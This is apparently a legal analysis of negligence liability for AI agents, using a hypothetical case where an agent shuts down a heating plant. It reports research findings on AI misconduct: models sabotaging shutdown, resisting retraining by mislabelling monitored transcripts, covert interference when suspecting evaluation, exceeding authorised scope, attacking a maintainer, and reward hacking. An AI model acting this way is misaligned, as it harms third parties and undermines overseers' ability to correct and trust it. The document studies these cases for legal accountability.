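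Gupta and colleagues cite an experiment in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism even though the prompt told them to allow shutdown, which looked like self-preservation. Other researchers then traced much of the behaviour to ambiguous instructions and the models' incentive to finish the task. This greatly weakens the claim that the models were trying to preserve themselves. It would not reassure people whose complaint is that an agent harmed them in order to finish its task.

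These rates also depend on how they are measured. In related research on whether narrow extra training makes a model broadly harmful, Gupta and colleagues graded the same answers in several ways. The share counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on the grading model and the threshold. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports similar problems in tests of agentic misalignment. One grading model had flagged about twice as many murders as it should have. An apparent difference of 8.3 percentage points between two versions of a model shrank to 0.2 when the researchers measured both in the same session. Errors this large can easily reverse a comparison between two models, but they could not by themselves produce Gemini 3.1 Pro's 62.1% from a true rate near zero.

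A model may also behave differently because it suspects a test. In 12 of its 20 runs in the sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in an evaluation, more than any other model. It interfered secretly in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, too small a difference to show that the suspicion affected its behavior. Lynch and colleagues concede that they cannot rule out such an effect.

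One of their experiments comes closer to causal evidence. They asked models to label transcripts in which another model had refused its operator's instructions, and the correct label was always "non-compliant". When the prompt said that transcripts with this label would be used to train the refusals away, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6% of the time. When the prompt reversed the consequence, the error rate fell to 16.7%. The transcripts were the same, so the stated consequence caused the drop. A stricter definition of the label also cut the errors under the original prompt to 6.7%, though the model then often declined to give a label. This matters in practice because developers use models to grade and monitor other models.

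Defenders of the research reply that waiting for better evidence can be harmful. Governments delayed action on tobacco and fossil fuels long after the harms were apparent, partly because opponents kept asking for more proof. Gupta and colleagues largely agree. They accept that behavioural evidence can justify monitoring, outside evaluation and incident reporting, and object only when researchers describe uncertain findings as settled. They also accept that exploratory work is useful if researchers label it exploratory, as Lynch and colleagues do when they call their cases "early warning signs".

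Tests may also miss dangerous models. A writer for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, doubts that current methods alone would reliably catch a misaligned frontier model about a year from now. A model might then pass only because the testers tried the wrong scenario, as Sonnet 4.6's mixed record suggests.

Like the critics, METR put little weight on synthetic demonstrations in its *Frontier Risk Report*, but it still found that overreach on hard tasks was routine. AISI's July runs are harder to dismiss as staged, because nobody designed them to provoke deception and the maintainer was real. But AISI does not yet know when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, or to what extent it believed it was in a fictional test.

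### Released products and models under test

All the intrusions described above happened while the models were being tested. AISI says that the configurations it used in July are not commercially available and that it has no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. A customer's version normally has its classifiers on, but these are meant to stop hacking and would not obviously stop an agent from switching off a boiler.

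The strongest evidence about released models concerns disobedience. In real use, they have exceeded their users' limits and sometimes hidden it, and many have done worse in simulations. The attack on the matplotlib maintainer shows that an agent can attack a stranger outside a test. Neither METR's catalogue nor the experiments show how often an ordinary task ends in injury or property damage, and a claimant who needs that figure would have to get it from the developer's records.

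Developers have figures on how often their models exceed their authorised scope. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra says the model stays within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and the company's safety overview says Astra is less likely to violate security and safety restrictions. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, from the software security company Socket, reports launch figures showing that Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. Socket complains that the launch announcement left out the independent tests in which Astra behaved badly, although the system card described them.

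Both sets of results can be accurate, because AISI tested a pre-release version without classifiers in a simulation modelled on earlier failures, while OpenAI ran its own test of its own product. Astra's 0% is therefore weak evidence that the model will respect limits everywhere. Sol's 48% is more useful to a claimant, because it comes from OpenAI itself and Sol was the company's leading cyber model until Astra replaced it. The figure proves what OpenAI knew when it launched Astra in September 2026, but not what it knew when it first released Sol.

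## When an unpredicted harm is still foreseeable

A developer can know that its model often exceeds its limits without knowing what the model will do next. A company facing a claim over such a model will probably say that nobody could have predicted the accident. That statement can mean three things, and only one is a defence to negligence.

A harm is unpredicted if nobody expected it. In the heating case, the property manager, the software firm and the AI company all failed to expect the shutdown. That is weak evidence that the shutdown was unforeseeable, because careless people often fail to expect the harm they cause. A motorist who looks at a phone while driving, for example, doesn't expect to hit anyone.

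A harm is unpredictable if nobody could have said beforehand which act would occur. An engineer with full access to the model's weights could not have worked out that the agent would open one particular old email that weekend. But a customer who slips on a wet floor can sue the shopkeeper who left it wet, even though the shopkeeper could not have known which customer would slip.

A claim fails only if the harm was unforeseeable, meaning that a reasonable person in the defendant's position would not have recognised the risk. A reasonable AI company knows the research on how agents behave, whereas a reasonable property manager may never have read any, so the shutdown could be foreseeable to the company but not to her. A court also has to consider what a reasonable company would have recognised at the time it acted, before the accident made the risk obvious.

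### Where foreseeability enters a claim

*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) finds that American courts consider foreseeability when deciding duty, breach and scope of liability in a negligence claim.

The judge decides whether the defendant owed a duty. Courts in Arizona and Wisconsin no longer consider foreseeability when deciding duty, in line with the Restatement (Third) of Torts. Most states still do, but in different ways. A few look only at whether conduct of that general type creates a range of risks. New York's courts examine the particular facts, so the AI company could argue there that it owed the clinic no duty because it could not foresee this kind of shutdown. If the judge agrees, the claim ends before a jury hears it. Kentucky's courts moved away from examining the facts so closely, largely because judges had been dismissing too many claims.

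The jury normally decides breach. It weighs the likelihood and seriousness of the foreseeable harm against the precautions available. The claimant doesn't have to show that anyone could have foreseen her exact injury. Abungu borrows an example from the legal scholar Jonathan Cardi, in which two friends drink the same amount and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers, but they were equally careless because both exposed other people to the same dangers.

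Juries also usually decide scope of liability, where the particular injury matters more. A claim may fail because the type of injury was unforeseeable, the chain of events was unexpected, or the victim was outside the area of foreseeable risk. The AI company could try all three arguments against the patient who took the spoiled medicine.

### How broadly to describe the risk

In the heating case, the clinic will say the harm was foreseeable because agents sometimes exceed their authority and cause damage. The AI company will say that nobody could have foreseen this particular agent using that particular email to shut down the plant. Both statements are accurate, and the harm could also be described at several levels of detail between them.

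| Description of the risk | Would a reasonable AI company have recognised it in late 2026? |
|---|---|
| An AI model may harm someone | Yes |
| An agent may exceed its authority and cause damage | Yes |
| An agent that can reach building equipment may switch off something other people rely on | Probably |
| An agent may use a login it finds in a mailbox to enter a system its user never mentioned | Arguable |
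| This agent would use this engineer's login to shut down this plant | No |

No formula tells a court which description to use. Older cases that have nothing to do with software show how judges have chosen.

In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad Co.* (1928), railway guards helped a man onto a moving train and knocked a parcel from his arms. The parcel contained fireworks, which exploded, and the shock toppled scales onto Helen Palsgraf at the other end of the platform. New York's highest court rejected her claim. Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that the guards might have wronged the man with the parcel, but that the railway owed Palsgraf no duty because nothing about the parcel suggested a danger to someone standing so far away. Judge William Andrews dissented, arguing that everyone owes a duty of care to the world at large and that foreseeability should be considered under proximate cause.

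The AI company would compare the patient to Palsgraf, since both were strangers hurt at the end of a long sequence of events. The software firm would find that comparison harder to make because it sold the agent to manage buildings, and neighbours who share a building's equipment are among the people most likely to be hurt when that equipment is switched off.

In *The Wagon Mound* (1961), an appeal from Australia, the Privy Council in London considered whether the kind of harm was foreseeable. A ship's crew carelessly spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour. The oil drifted to a wharf where welders were working, caught fire and damaged the wharf. The trial judge found that the crew could not reasonably have known that such oil would burn on water. They could have foreseen that it would foul the wharf, but fouling was a different kind of damage, so the wharf's owners lost their claim for the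 fire.

Five years later, the owners of two other ships damaged in the same fire won before the same court because they had better evidence. It showed that the engineer on the defendant's ship should have recognised a small risk of fire, and the court held that a reasonable person would not ignore even a small risk that was so easy to avoid. Foreseeability can therefore depend on what a claimant can prove about knowledge in the defendant's trade. A clinic whose heating failed in 2023 would have had little evidence about how agents behave, but by late 2026 such a clinic could rely on METR's finding that agents facing hard tasks routinely overreach.

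The clinic's best precedent is *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), a Scottish case that went to the House of Lords. Post Office workers left an open manhole under a tent in an Edinburgh street, with paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy played with a lamp, which fell into the hole and caused an explosion that burned him badly. The Lords allowed the claim even though nobody could have foreseen the explosion, because the lamp was a known source of danger and anyone could have foreseen that a child might burn himself on it. The clinic would say that its own harm was also of an ordinary kind, since an agent that was trying to save energy turned off equipment that other people needed, and that only the agent's use of the login in the old email was surprising. This argument is more persuasive if the software firm had connected the agent to the building's equipment than if it had deliberately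 blocked the agent from the plant controls.

The defendants would prefer *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing*, which the English Court of Appeal decided soon after *Hughes*. A factory worker knocked an asbestos-cement lid into a vat of molten liquid. A minute or two later the heat changed the lid chemically, and the liquid erupted over a man standing nearby. Nobody in the industry had known this could happen. The injured man pointed out that a splash was foreseeable and would also have burned him, but the court treated an eruption as different from a splash and rejected his claim.

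*Hughes* and *Doughty* are hard to reconcile, since both claimants suffered burns from a source that everyone knew could burn. The judges in *Doughty* described the risk more narrowly, and they had some reason to, because the eruption depended on chemistry that nobody knew about. If restarting the plant in the heating case had set off a reaction in old refrigerant that no chemist had recorded, and the fumes had poisoned a nurse, the AI company could rely on *Doughty*. The actual shutdown was much less mysterious, because people have known for decades that a password left in an email may let an intruder in.

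The Restatement (Third) offers American courts a test in section 29, which limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the defendant's conduct wrongful. In one of its illustrations, a hunter hands a loaded shotgun to a child, who drops it and breaks her toe. The hunter is not liable for the broken toe, because his conduct was careless only in creating the risk that someone would be shot.

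A court that followed Section 29 would start with what each defendant did wrong. If the AI company never tested whether its model would use logins it came across, that was careless because the model might enter other people's systems and do damage there, and the shutdown fits that risk well. If the manager's only mistake was to put private correspondence at risk, the spoiled medicine, like the broken toe, probably falls outside that risk.

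Lior (2024) points out in *Holding AI Accountable* that the Restatement leaves it to the factfinder's "judgment and common sense" to decide how detailed the description of the risk should be. Two scholars have argued that for AI the description should be broad.

### The argument from developers' choices

Abungu argues that a novel causal pathway should not save a developer. His argument runs roughly as follows.

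1. A negligence claim fails if the harm was unforeseeable, and developers will say that theirs was because the agent reached it by a novel, complex or obscure route.
2. Agents are opaque and unpredictable because of choices that developers made, and not because the technology has to be that way.
3. Developers made those choices to gain accuracy, efficiency and commercial success, at the expense of models that people can understand and predict.
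4. A developer should not escape liability by relying on unpredictability that its own engineering decisions produced.
5. Tort law protects people's bodies more strongly than it protects purely financial interests.
6. Where the foreseeability test makes it hard for an injured person to succeed, courts should therefore relax it in that person's favour.

Abungu calls decisions about what to specify and what to leave out "abstraction choices", a term he takes from work by Andrew Selbst and colleagues. An engineer who designs a coffee machine specifies that water and beans go in and coffee comes out, but not where the water comes from. Similarly, a developer using reinforcement learning specifies what earns a reward and leaves the model to find its own way of earning it. Abungu says developers could have used more transparent methods, such as decision trees or hand-written rules, but mostly chose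 not to because the results would have been less accurate or harder to scale.

This is the weakest part of the argument. A decision tree can't read a manager's plain-English request and search her mailbox for invoices. For a general-purpose agent, the realistic alternative to an opaque model may be no agent at all, and it is much harder to show that a reasonable developer would have chosen that. Abungu replies that a practice can be careless even if the whole industry follows it. That is settled law, but it doesn't show that using opaque models is careless.

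His argument barely depends on the claim about alternatives. Even if these models are inherently unpredictable, developers know this and release them anyway, and that knowledge is enough to make the general risk foreseeable.

Abungu also relies on cases in which a court shifted the burden of proof because the defendant had made the claimant's case hard to prove. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters fired carelessly and the injured man could not show whose shot had hit him, so the court required each hunter to prove that his shot had not. But the injured man had already shown that both hunters were careless. Abungu would relax the foreseeability test before anyone has shown that the developer was careless, so the comparison gives his argument only limited support.

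His proposal covers only personal injury by highly autonomous agents, in claims against their developers, and it changes only the law of duty. Judges would treat a personal injury as foreseeable whenever it results from an agent's misuse, misalignment or malfunction. Oregon's courts already presume foreseeability when deciding duty, so they would not have to change anything. Courts in Iowa and Nebraska presume a duty but allow policy reasons to displace it. Under the proposal, only an extraordinary reason, such as a threat to national security, would be enough. The proposal would matter most in states like New York. In the heating case, it would help the patient but not the clinic, because the clinic's claim for the spoiled medicine is for property damage.

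Abungu would leave breach and scope of liability as they are, so the AI company could still argue to the jury that the route from the old email to the spoiled medicine was too strange. The existing cases are not very favourable to that argument. Abungu's example of an unexpected chain of events is a case in which a collision sent a railway engine round a circular track until it crashed again and hurt a passenger. His example of a victim outside the area of foreseeable risk is a 1938 case in which a taxi hit a building and loosened a stone, which killed a bystander while people were removing the taxi. Yet both courts held that the injury was foreseeable.

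### Lior's version

Lior reaches a similar result without changing the law. She divides the risks of AI into misuse, capability failures (the system does its job badly) and alignment failures (the system pursues goals other than those people gave it). A malfunction, as this report uses the term, could be either kind of failure. Misreading the plan of the basement is a capability failure, while the agent's use of a stranger's login to meet its target is probably closer to an alignment failure.

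Lior thinks the damage from capability failures is usually foreseeable. She finds alignment failures harder, because experts constantly warn about them but can hardly say which one will happen next. She would describe the risk in general terms because AI companies know about the problem and sell their models anyway, which makes it fair to hold them responsible for the general risk. She also expects that companies would otherwise use the alignment problem to avoid liability altogether and so have less reason to be careful.

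Her proposal concerns proximate cause, where juries already have the freedom she wants them to use. It therefore covers what Abungu's argument does not. A patient suing in New York might need Abungu's argument to get the claim past the judge and this proposal to persuade the jury. No appellate court has adopted either for AI.

### Objections to a broad description

Any harm is foreseeable if it is described broadly enough. Lior's argument is open to this objection when she mentions the thought experiment of an AI that uses up the earth's resources to make paperclips, and concludes that it is "certainly foreseeable" that AI will cause catastrophic risks. If such a general warning were enough, every accident involving AI would be foreseeable and the test would serve no purpose.

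Section 29 suggests a sensible limit, which is that the description should be specific enough to identify a precaution the defendant could have taken. The only precaution suggested by "An AI model may harm someone" is keeping the model off the market. A more specific description, such as "An agent that can reach building equipment may switch off something other people rely on", suggests requiring a person's approval. Adding the exact email and plant doesn't help, because the approval step would have been the same for any of them. On this approach, the third and fourth descriptions in the table are the most useful. A developer could also concede that the harm was foreseeable and still win by showing that it took reasonable care.

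Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating, whom Abungu discusses, object to removing foreseeability from the law of duty because people can't take precautions against something they can't anticipate, so making them liable for it is unlikely to make them more careful. Abungu answers that juries would still consider foreseeability when they decide breach and scope of liability. He adds that an easier duty test might encourage developers to build more transparent models. The first answer is convincing, but the second assumes that transparent models could perform the same tasks as opaque ones.

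In practice, hindsight can make a harm seem more foreseeable than it was. In a 1995 experiment, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people to judge whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. About three-quarters of those who considered it in advance thought a flood was too unlikely to justify the cost. Most of those who were told that the flood had happened found the city negligent for not taking the precaution. Telling them about hindsight bias did not noticeably reduce it. Jurors who know that the agent used the engineer's login may likewise think this was obviously going to happen.

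A moderately general description of the harm may help jurors avoid hindsight bias. Papers and incident reports from before the accident can show them whether agents were known to exceed their authority. It is much harder for jurors to set aside what they now know and imagine how likely this particular shutdown seemed. A developer that never looked for such reports is still judged by what a reasonable developer would have recognised.

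Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, raises a different objection to Lior's approach. General foreseeability helps to show that someone owed a duty, but not how to divide fault when several parties contributed to the harm. In the heating case, the AI company and the software firm could both foresee that an agent might exceed its authority, and perhaps the manager could too, but a jury couldn't use that to decide how much each of them should pay.

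Yao proposes that courts use the agent's log to examine the harmful step itself. They would check whether the user had set a goal, whether the log connects that goal to the step, whether the agent had permission to take the step, and whether the step crossed a high-risk boundary without confirmation. In the heating case, the log would show the manager's target, the invoice search, the login, and then the shutdown, which nobody had permitted or confirmed. That points towards liability for whoever failed to require confirmation, probably the software firm. But the log doesn't show what each party should have expected, so Yao's method can only supplement the foreseeability test.

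A wholly new kind of harm may still go uncompensated. Abungu accepts this and wants developers to remain free of liability for outlandish harms. The nurse poisoned by an unknown chemical reaction would probably lose, as the claimant in *Doughty* did, but the next victim of the same reaction might well win, because the danger would by then be known.

### Whether the agent's own act breaks the chain

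A defendant can admit carelessness and still argue that a later, independent event was the real cause of the harm. American lawyers call such an event an intervening cause, and a superseding cause if it ends the defendant's liability. English lawyers say it breaks the chain of causation. The AI company might argue that the agent's own decision to use the login was such an event.

Courts have often rejected this argument even when a person committed the later act. In *Derdiarian v. Felix Contracting Corp.* (1980), a driver who had neglected to take his epilepsy medicine had a seizure and crashed into a roadworks site, where hot enamel from a kettle severely burned a worker. The contractor blamed the driver. New York's highest court upheld the verdict against the contractor because a car entering the site was exactly the danger that proper barriers should have guarded against.

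The argument is weaker still for an AI agent. If it was careless to release an untested agent or leave it unsupervised, that was because the agent might do something nobody had told it to do. When the agent does so, that risk has come about. Its act no more breaks the chain of causation than the explosion of a boiler with a faulty valve does.

Some scholars take the argument more seriously. Abungu reports that Yaniv Benhamou and Justine Ferland think an AI system's unforeseeable acts often break the link between a human error and the harm. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) say that autonomy shields developers, deployers and users because it obscures the foreseeability and intention that legal doctrines depend on. They would let courts treat an AI system's own predictive processing as a stand-in for foresight. This might help the clinic if the agent had noted in its log that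 the plant could serve a neighbour. But the jury must decide what the companies should have foreseen, and a note the agent made minutes before the shutdown is weak evidence of that unless someone could have read it in time.

The AI company would have a stronger defense if it blamed a person. If a nurse at the clinic saw from the refrigerator's alarm that the medicine had been warm all weekend and gave it to the patient anyway, a court might find that her decision broke the chain of causation. If she had merely forgotten to check the thermometer, the court probably would not, because ordinary carelessness by staff is foreseeable. The clinic might still have to bear part of the loss in that case.

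California has dealt with part of this by statute. Section 1714.46 of its Civil Code, added by AB 316, bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" the AI from asserting as a defence that it "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff" (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). This would cover all three businesses in the heating case. Defendants may still present any other defence, including evidence on causation or foreseeability, and evidence that another person or entity was at fault.

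The legislature acted pre-emptively. The California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis of the bill, found no example of such a defence succeeding. It cited a failed attempt by Air Canada, which told a Canadian tribunal that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay a passenger $812.02. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology industry group, had opposed the bill because they feared it would exclude evidence about causation and foreseeability, but the enacted text expressly allows that evidence.

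If the heating case arose in California, the AI company could not argue that it owes nothing because the agent acted on its own, but it could still argue that no reasonable developer would have recognised the risk of such a shutdown. A judge may have trouble separating the two arguments because they would rely on much of the same evidence. The statute makes the most difference to causation. Calling the agent's decision a superseding cause seems to repeat the forbidden argument in different words, but blaming the nurse does not. The statute does not specify how broadly courts should describe the risk, so the clinic and the AI company would have the same dispute over foreseeability in California as elsewhere.

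England has no equivalent statute. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published the final version of its non-binding statement on 7 July 2026, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). According to Burges Salmon's summary, *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, the Taskforce sees no conceptual reason why negligence cannot apply to AI, and considers a careless user likely to be liable for foreseeable harm.

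Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports that the Taskforce thinks a developer is more likely to be liable for harm an AI system causes in its autonomous mode the more the system can do without human input. This view conflicts with the idea that an agent's own act protects its developer. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* says developers could also face liability where they have created a "source of danger", which is similar to the reasoning about the paraffin lamp in *Hughes*.

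The Taskforce also concluded that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable downstream harms, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* (2026). But nobody is normally liable in negligence for unforeseeable harm, so this conclusion would help the AI company only if an English judge first described the risk narrowly enough to make the shutdown unforeseeable.

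## What precautions reasonable care requires

Carmakers know that some of their cars will kill people, but the law lets them sell cars if they take reasonable care. Similarly, the clinic in the heating case must show that a careful AI company would have done more about the danger.

Under section 3 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, quoted in the H2O open legal casebook chapter *Breach of Duty*, a person is negligent if she does not use reasonable care under all the circumstances. The main factors are the foreseeable likelihood of harm, its foreseeable severity, and the burden of precautions that would eliminate or reduce the risk.

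### Hand's formula and the missing precaution

The best-known way of combining these factors comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a decision by the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit about a barge that sank in New York in January 1944. Two men from a tug readjusted the barge's mooring lines, which soon gave way. The barge drifted against a tanker, whose propeller broke a hole in it. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but nobody noticed the leak because the barge's attendant had left 21 hours before it broke loose.

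Judge Learned Hand wrote that a barge owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break loose (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is careless if it omits a precaution for which B is less than P multiplied by L.

Hand put no figures into his formula. He considered the crowded wartime harbour and the short January days, and held that the owner should have had an attendant aboard during working hours unless the man had some excuse for being away. He left open whether an attendant had to be there at night.

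The barge's owner was itself claiming compensation, so its carelessness reduced what it could recover. An omitted precaution counts only against the harm it would have prevented. An attendant could not have stopped the barge from breaking loose, so the owner recovered in full for the collision damage. But an attendant could have called for the pumps, so the owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

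Claimants usually proceed in the same way, by naming something specific that the defendant failed to do. Fathom, an organisation that works on AI governance, gives the example of lawsuits over data breaches, in which claimants complain of a missing firewall, weak encryption or a known vulnerability that nobody fixed. A complaint that the AI company should have made a safer model would be too vague. The clinic does better to say that the company should have made the agent ask before using a login it had found. (Courts sometimes let a jury infer carelessness from the accident itself.)

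The clinic must then show that the precaution would have helped, which is hardest when the missing precaution is a test. Courts have sometimes made this easier. Ramakrishnan cites *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), in which Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act was careless because it made a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happened, a jury may find that the carelessness caused it. In an older case, a ship's captain did not turn back for a crewman who had gone overboard at an unknown time in the previous five hours. Nobody could show that a search would have found him, but the court awarded full damages. No appellate court has yet applied this reasoning to a developer that skipped a test.

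### A worked example

Suppose an AI company's agents work in thousands of buildings and injure 20 people a year, with an average loss of $400,000 per injury. The company could make agents ask a person before they touch any system outside their task. This step would cost $3 million a year, including the value customers lose while agents wait for answers, and would cut injuries from 20 to five. Avoiding 15 injuries saves $6 million a year, which is more than the step costs, so reasonable care requires it.

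A victim of one of the five remaining accidents might argue that the company should have barred its agents from operating building controls. Reasonable care does not require this ban, because it would save the remaining $2 million but cost another $40 million a year, since many customers want the agent to run buildings. Even though the company knew that its agents would injure about five people a year, the victim will lose unless she can name another precaution that was worth its cost.

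A precaution is always compared with the next best one. Suppose instead that a ban cost $7 million in total, prevented $8 million of harm and made the confirmation step unnecessary. It would look worthwhile compared with doing nothing. But it would cost $4 million more than the confirmation step and prevent only $2 million more harm, so reasonable care would still not require it. Grady analyses breach this way in *Causation and Foreseeability*, weighing the added cost of precaution against the reduction in expected harm.

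It is less clear whose costs count. Perry (2024) imagines a bus driver who could slow down at a cost of $50 and reduce the risk to pedestrians by $500. Under the traditional test, he should. But if his passengers are medical practitioners on their way to a hospital, the delay also deprives patients of care worth about $480. The full cost of slowing down is then about $530, more than the $500 benefit. Perry says the traditional definition of negligence omits the patients' loss and so requires a precaution that leaves society worse off.

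Ramakrishnan thinks negligence law can count such losses, for instance when a judge rules that there is no duty because liability would harm the community. The difference could matter for AI. If the confirmation step also delayed energy savings worth $4 million to people other than the customers, its full cost would be $7 million, and it would no longer be worthwhile.

Jurors seldom do this arithmetic. Under California's standard instruction, which Ramakrishnan quotes, they must decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation. The instruction contains no formula, but lawyers can still use the figures to persuade jurors.

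### When nobody knows the probabilities

Nobody has counted how many people AI agents injure each year, but a rough figure is often enough. Suppose the confirmation step prevents three-quarters of injuries, however many there are, and the other figures stay the same.

| Injuries a year without precautions | Harm prevented by the confirmation step (cost: $3 million) | Further harm prevented by the ban (cost: another $40 million) |
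|---|---|---|
| 4 | $1.2 million | $0.4 million |
| 10 | $3 million | $1 million |
| 20 | $6 million | $2 million |
| 40 | $12 million | $4 million |
| 400 | $120 million | $40 million |

The confirmation step is worth its cost if agents would otherwise injure more than 10 people a year, and the ban only if they would injure more than 400. A jury that thinks the number is between 15 and 100 can therefore conclude that the confirmation step is justified and the ban is not, without a more precise estimate.

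If the range of estimated injuries includes the break-even point, a careful company has to consider the average. Suppose it thinks four injuries a year and 40 are equally likely. The average is 22, and at that number the step would prevent $6.6 million of harm. Reasonable care requires the step, even though there is an even chance that it will cost more than it saves.

The company might also pay for a study to find out which number is right. Without it, the company's best choice is to install the step, for an average net gain of $3.6 million. If the study settled the question, the company would install the step only in the bad case, for an average net gain of $4.5 million. The study is therefore worth up to $900,000. If it would cost $200,000, failing to commission it is itself careless, and the company can't defend itself by saying that it didn't know the risk.

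Hand's formula is far less useful for catastrophes than for accidents like the one at the clinic. Suppose there is also some chance each year that an agent with access to building controls will cause an accident costing $5 billion, which only the ban would prevent. If the chance is 1%, the ban prevents an extra $50 million of expected harm, and care requires it. If the chance is 0.5%, the ban prevents an extra $25 million, which is less than its $40 million cost even after adding the $2 million from ordinary injuries. A jury could not tell from the tests and incidents reported so far which probability was right.

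### Precautions a claimant could name

Developers rarely publish both what a precaution costs and how much harm it prevents. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mostly about how precautions affect a model's behaviour in tests, so a claimant would still need an expert to connect that evidence to injuries.

Developers can take some precautions during training. A developer that rewards an agent for saving energy in a simulated building can add neighbours to the simulation and penalise the agent for cutting off their heat. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright, Uesato and colleagues, 2025) gives some evidence that correcting rewards matters beyond the task being trained. The researchers trained a model on coding tasks in which it could cheat. After learning to cheat, it also behaved badly in other settings, and in 12% of attempts it sabotaged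 code meant to help detect such behaviour. Preventing the cheating was one of three remedies that worked. To use this in court, the clinic would need the company's training records and an expert who could identify the faulty reward.

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan, Tay and Winter argue that developers should design agents to comply with a broad set of laws even when their users want something else. An agent trained to do this should refuse to enter a control system with a stolen login, because that is probably a computer crime. It might still carry out a shutdown that was reckless but lawful.

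Such training can have a large effect in tests. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen et al. (2025) taught OpenAI's o3 model to reason about written rules against covert behaviour before it acted, and its rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. A few serious failures remained, and the trained model was more likely to recognise that it was being tested, which may account for part of the improvement. The rules were also much simpler than a legal code. Negligence law requires only reasonable care, and a model can't apply that standard without judging what is reasonable.

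Testing for harmful tendencies is the precaution most likely to feature in a claim, because every other precaution depends on knowing what to guard against. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, a pending suit over a teenager's suicide, the plaintiffs allege that the company squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week to launch before a rival. OpenAI responds that it tested the model thoroughly and that the model passed. No court has ruled on either claim. The heating case would depend on the narrower question of whether anyone had tested how the agent behaved when it could meet a target only by exceeding its authority. A general testing programme that omitted this would not fully answer the claim.

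The prospect of liability may discourage testing. Ramakrishnan points out that a test result can later help a claimant prove causation, and can show that the company knew of the risk, which exposes it to punitive damages. Makers of drugs and cars have the same incentive not to test, but regulators require them to. Negligence law gives companies some incentive to test, since a jury may find a company careless solely because it didn't.

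Staged release, which means giving a model to a few users before releasing it to the public, is a common precaution against misuse. According to Ramakrishnan, Anthropic released a powerful recent model to certain parties, including custodians of critical infrastructure, before releasing it more widely. Staged release can also reveal malfunctions while few people are exposed to them, but it is less likely to reveal rare ones. If agents deployed to all customers would injure 20 people a year, a three-month trial with 5% of those customers would cause 0.25 injuries on average, and most likely none. A trial is much more informative if the company also looks for harmless oversteps, such as an agent that opens a system outside its task and does nothing there.

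Publishing a model's weights rules out most later precautions. Ramakrishnan notes that anyone with modest technical skill can then remove the model's safeguards by further training. A court should also weigh the benefits of open release, which may increase competition and lets independent researchers inspect the weights, something they generally cannot do through a programming interface. A company that published the weights of an agent with a known tendency to exceed its authority would have to show that these benefits justified giving up the ability to fix it.

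Narrow default permissions impose little burden and would probably have prevented the shutdown. The software firm could have limited the agent to the invoice folder and to reading the building's meters, and let the manager extend its access. In 2025 OpenAI's Operator agent ordered eggs for $31 on its user's credit card, although, according to Ramakrishnan, nothing in the user's instructions warranted the purchase. An agent without access to the card could not have done that. Telling an agent about its limits is a weaker precaution than enforcing them, since GPT-6 Astra still occasionally attacked simulated outside targets after AISI had specified which systems were in scope.

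A confirmation step works only if somebody pays attention to it. Tschider (2024), in *Humans Outside the Loop*, argues that putting a person in charge of an unsafe system does not make it safe. People tend to trust automated decisions and usually don't know how the system can fail. Having a supervisor may also let the system's maker shift the blame. Suppose that busy managers in the worked example approve most requests without reading them, so the step prevents only five injuries instead of 15. The step then saves $2 million but costs $3 million, so reasonable care no longer requires it. The software firm would do better to ask for approval rarely and to state the consequence plainly, such as "this will switch off equipment that may serve other tenants".

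Good evidence supports monitoring after release, since METR thought routine monitoring could have caught all 44 incidents in its catalogue. But monitoring has to be fast. The alarm in AISI's July tests came only after three days, and the clinic's medicine would have spoiled well before then.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that automated filters, which work in a similar way, cut the success rate of attempts to get round a model's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%. The filters made the model refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests and added 23.7% to the computing needed to run it. Anthropic has since reported versions that need much less computing. These filters are designed to detect help with weapons, not agents that exceed their authority, so the figures are only a rough guide to the burden of comparable monitoring. That burden can also fall quickly, so an omission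 that was reasonable in early 2025 may be careless now.

A company's duty continues after an incident. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), a case about a diet drug, Pennsylvania's highest court said the duty ranges along a continuum from giving a warning, to giving a stronger one, to taking the product off the market. A developer that offers its model only through its own servers can withdraw it in minutes, or block only one function. If another customer's agent had shut down a neighbour's equipment a month before the clinic lost its heat, the company's failure to block that function would be much easier to criticise than its decision to release the model.

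Warnings are easy to give, but they work only if someone receives them and can act on them. The clinic and the patient would never have seen a warning addressed to the property manager. But a warning that the agent might use any login it found could have protected them, because she could then have restricted its access to her mailbox. A general notice that "AI can make mistakes" would have given her no reason to change anything. Courts help claimants by presuming that a person would have heeded an adequate warning.

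### Whether care can require not releasing a model

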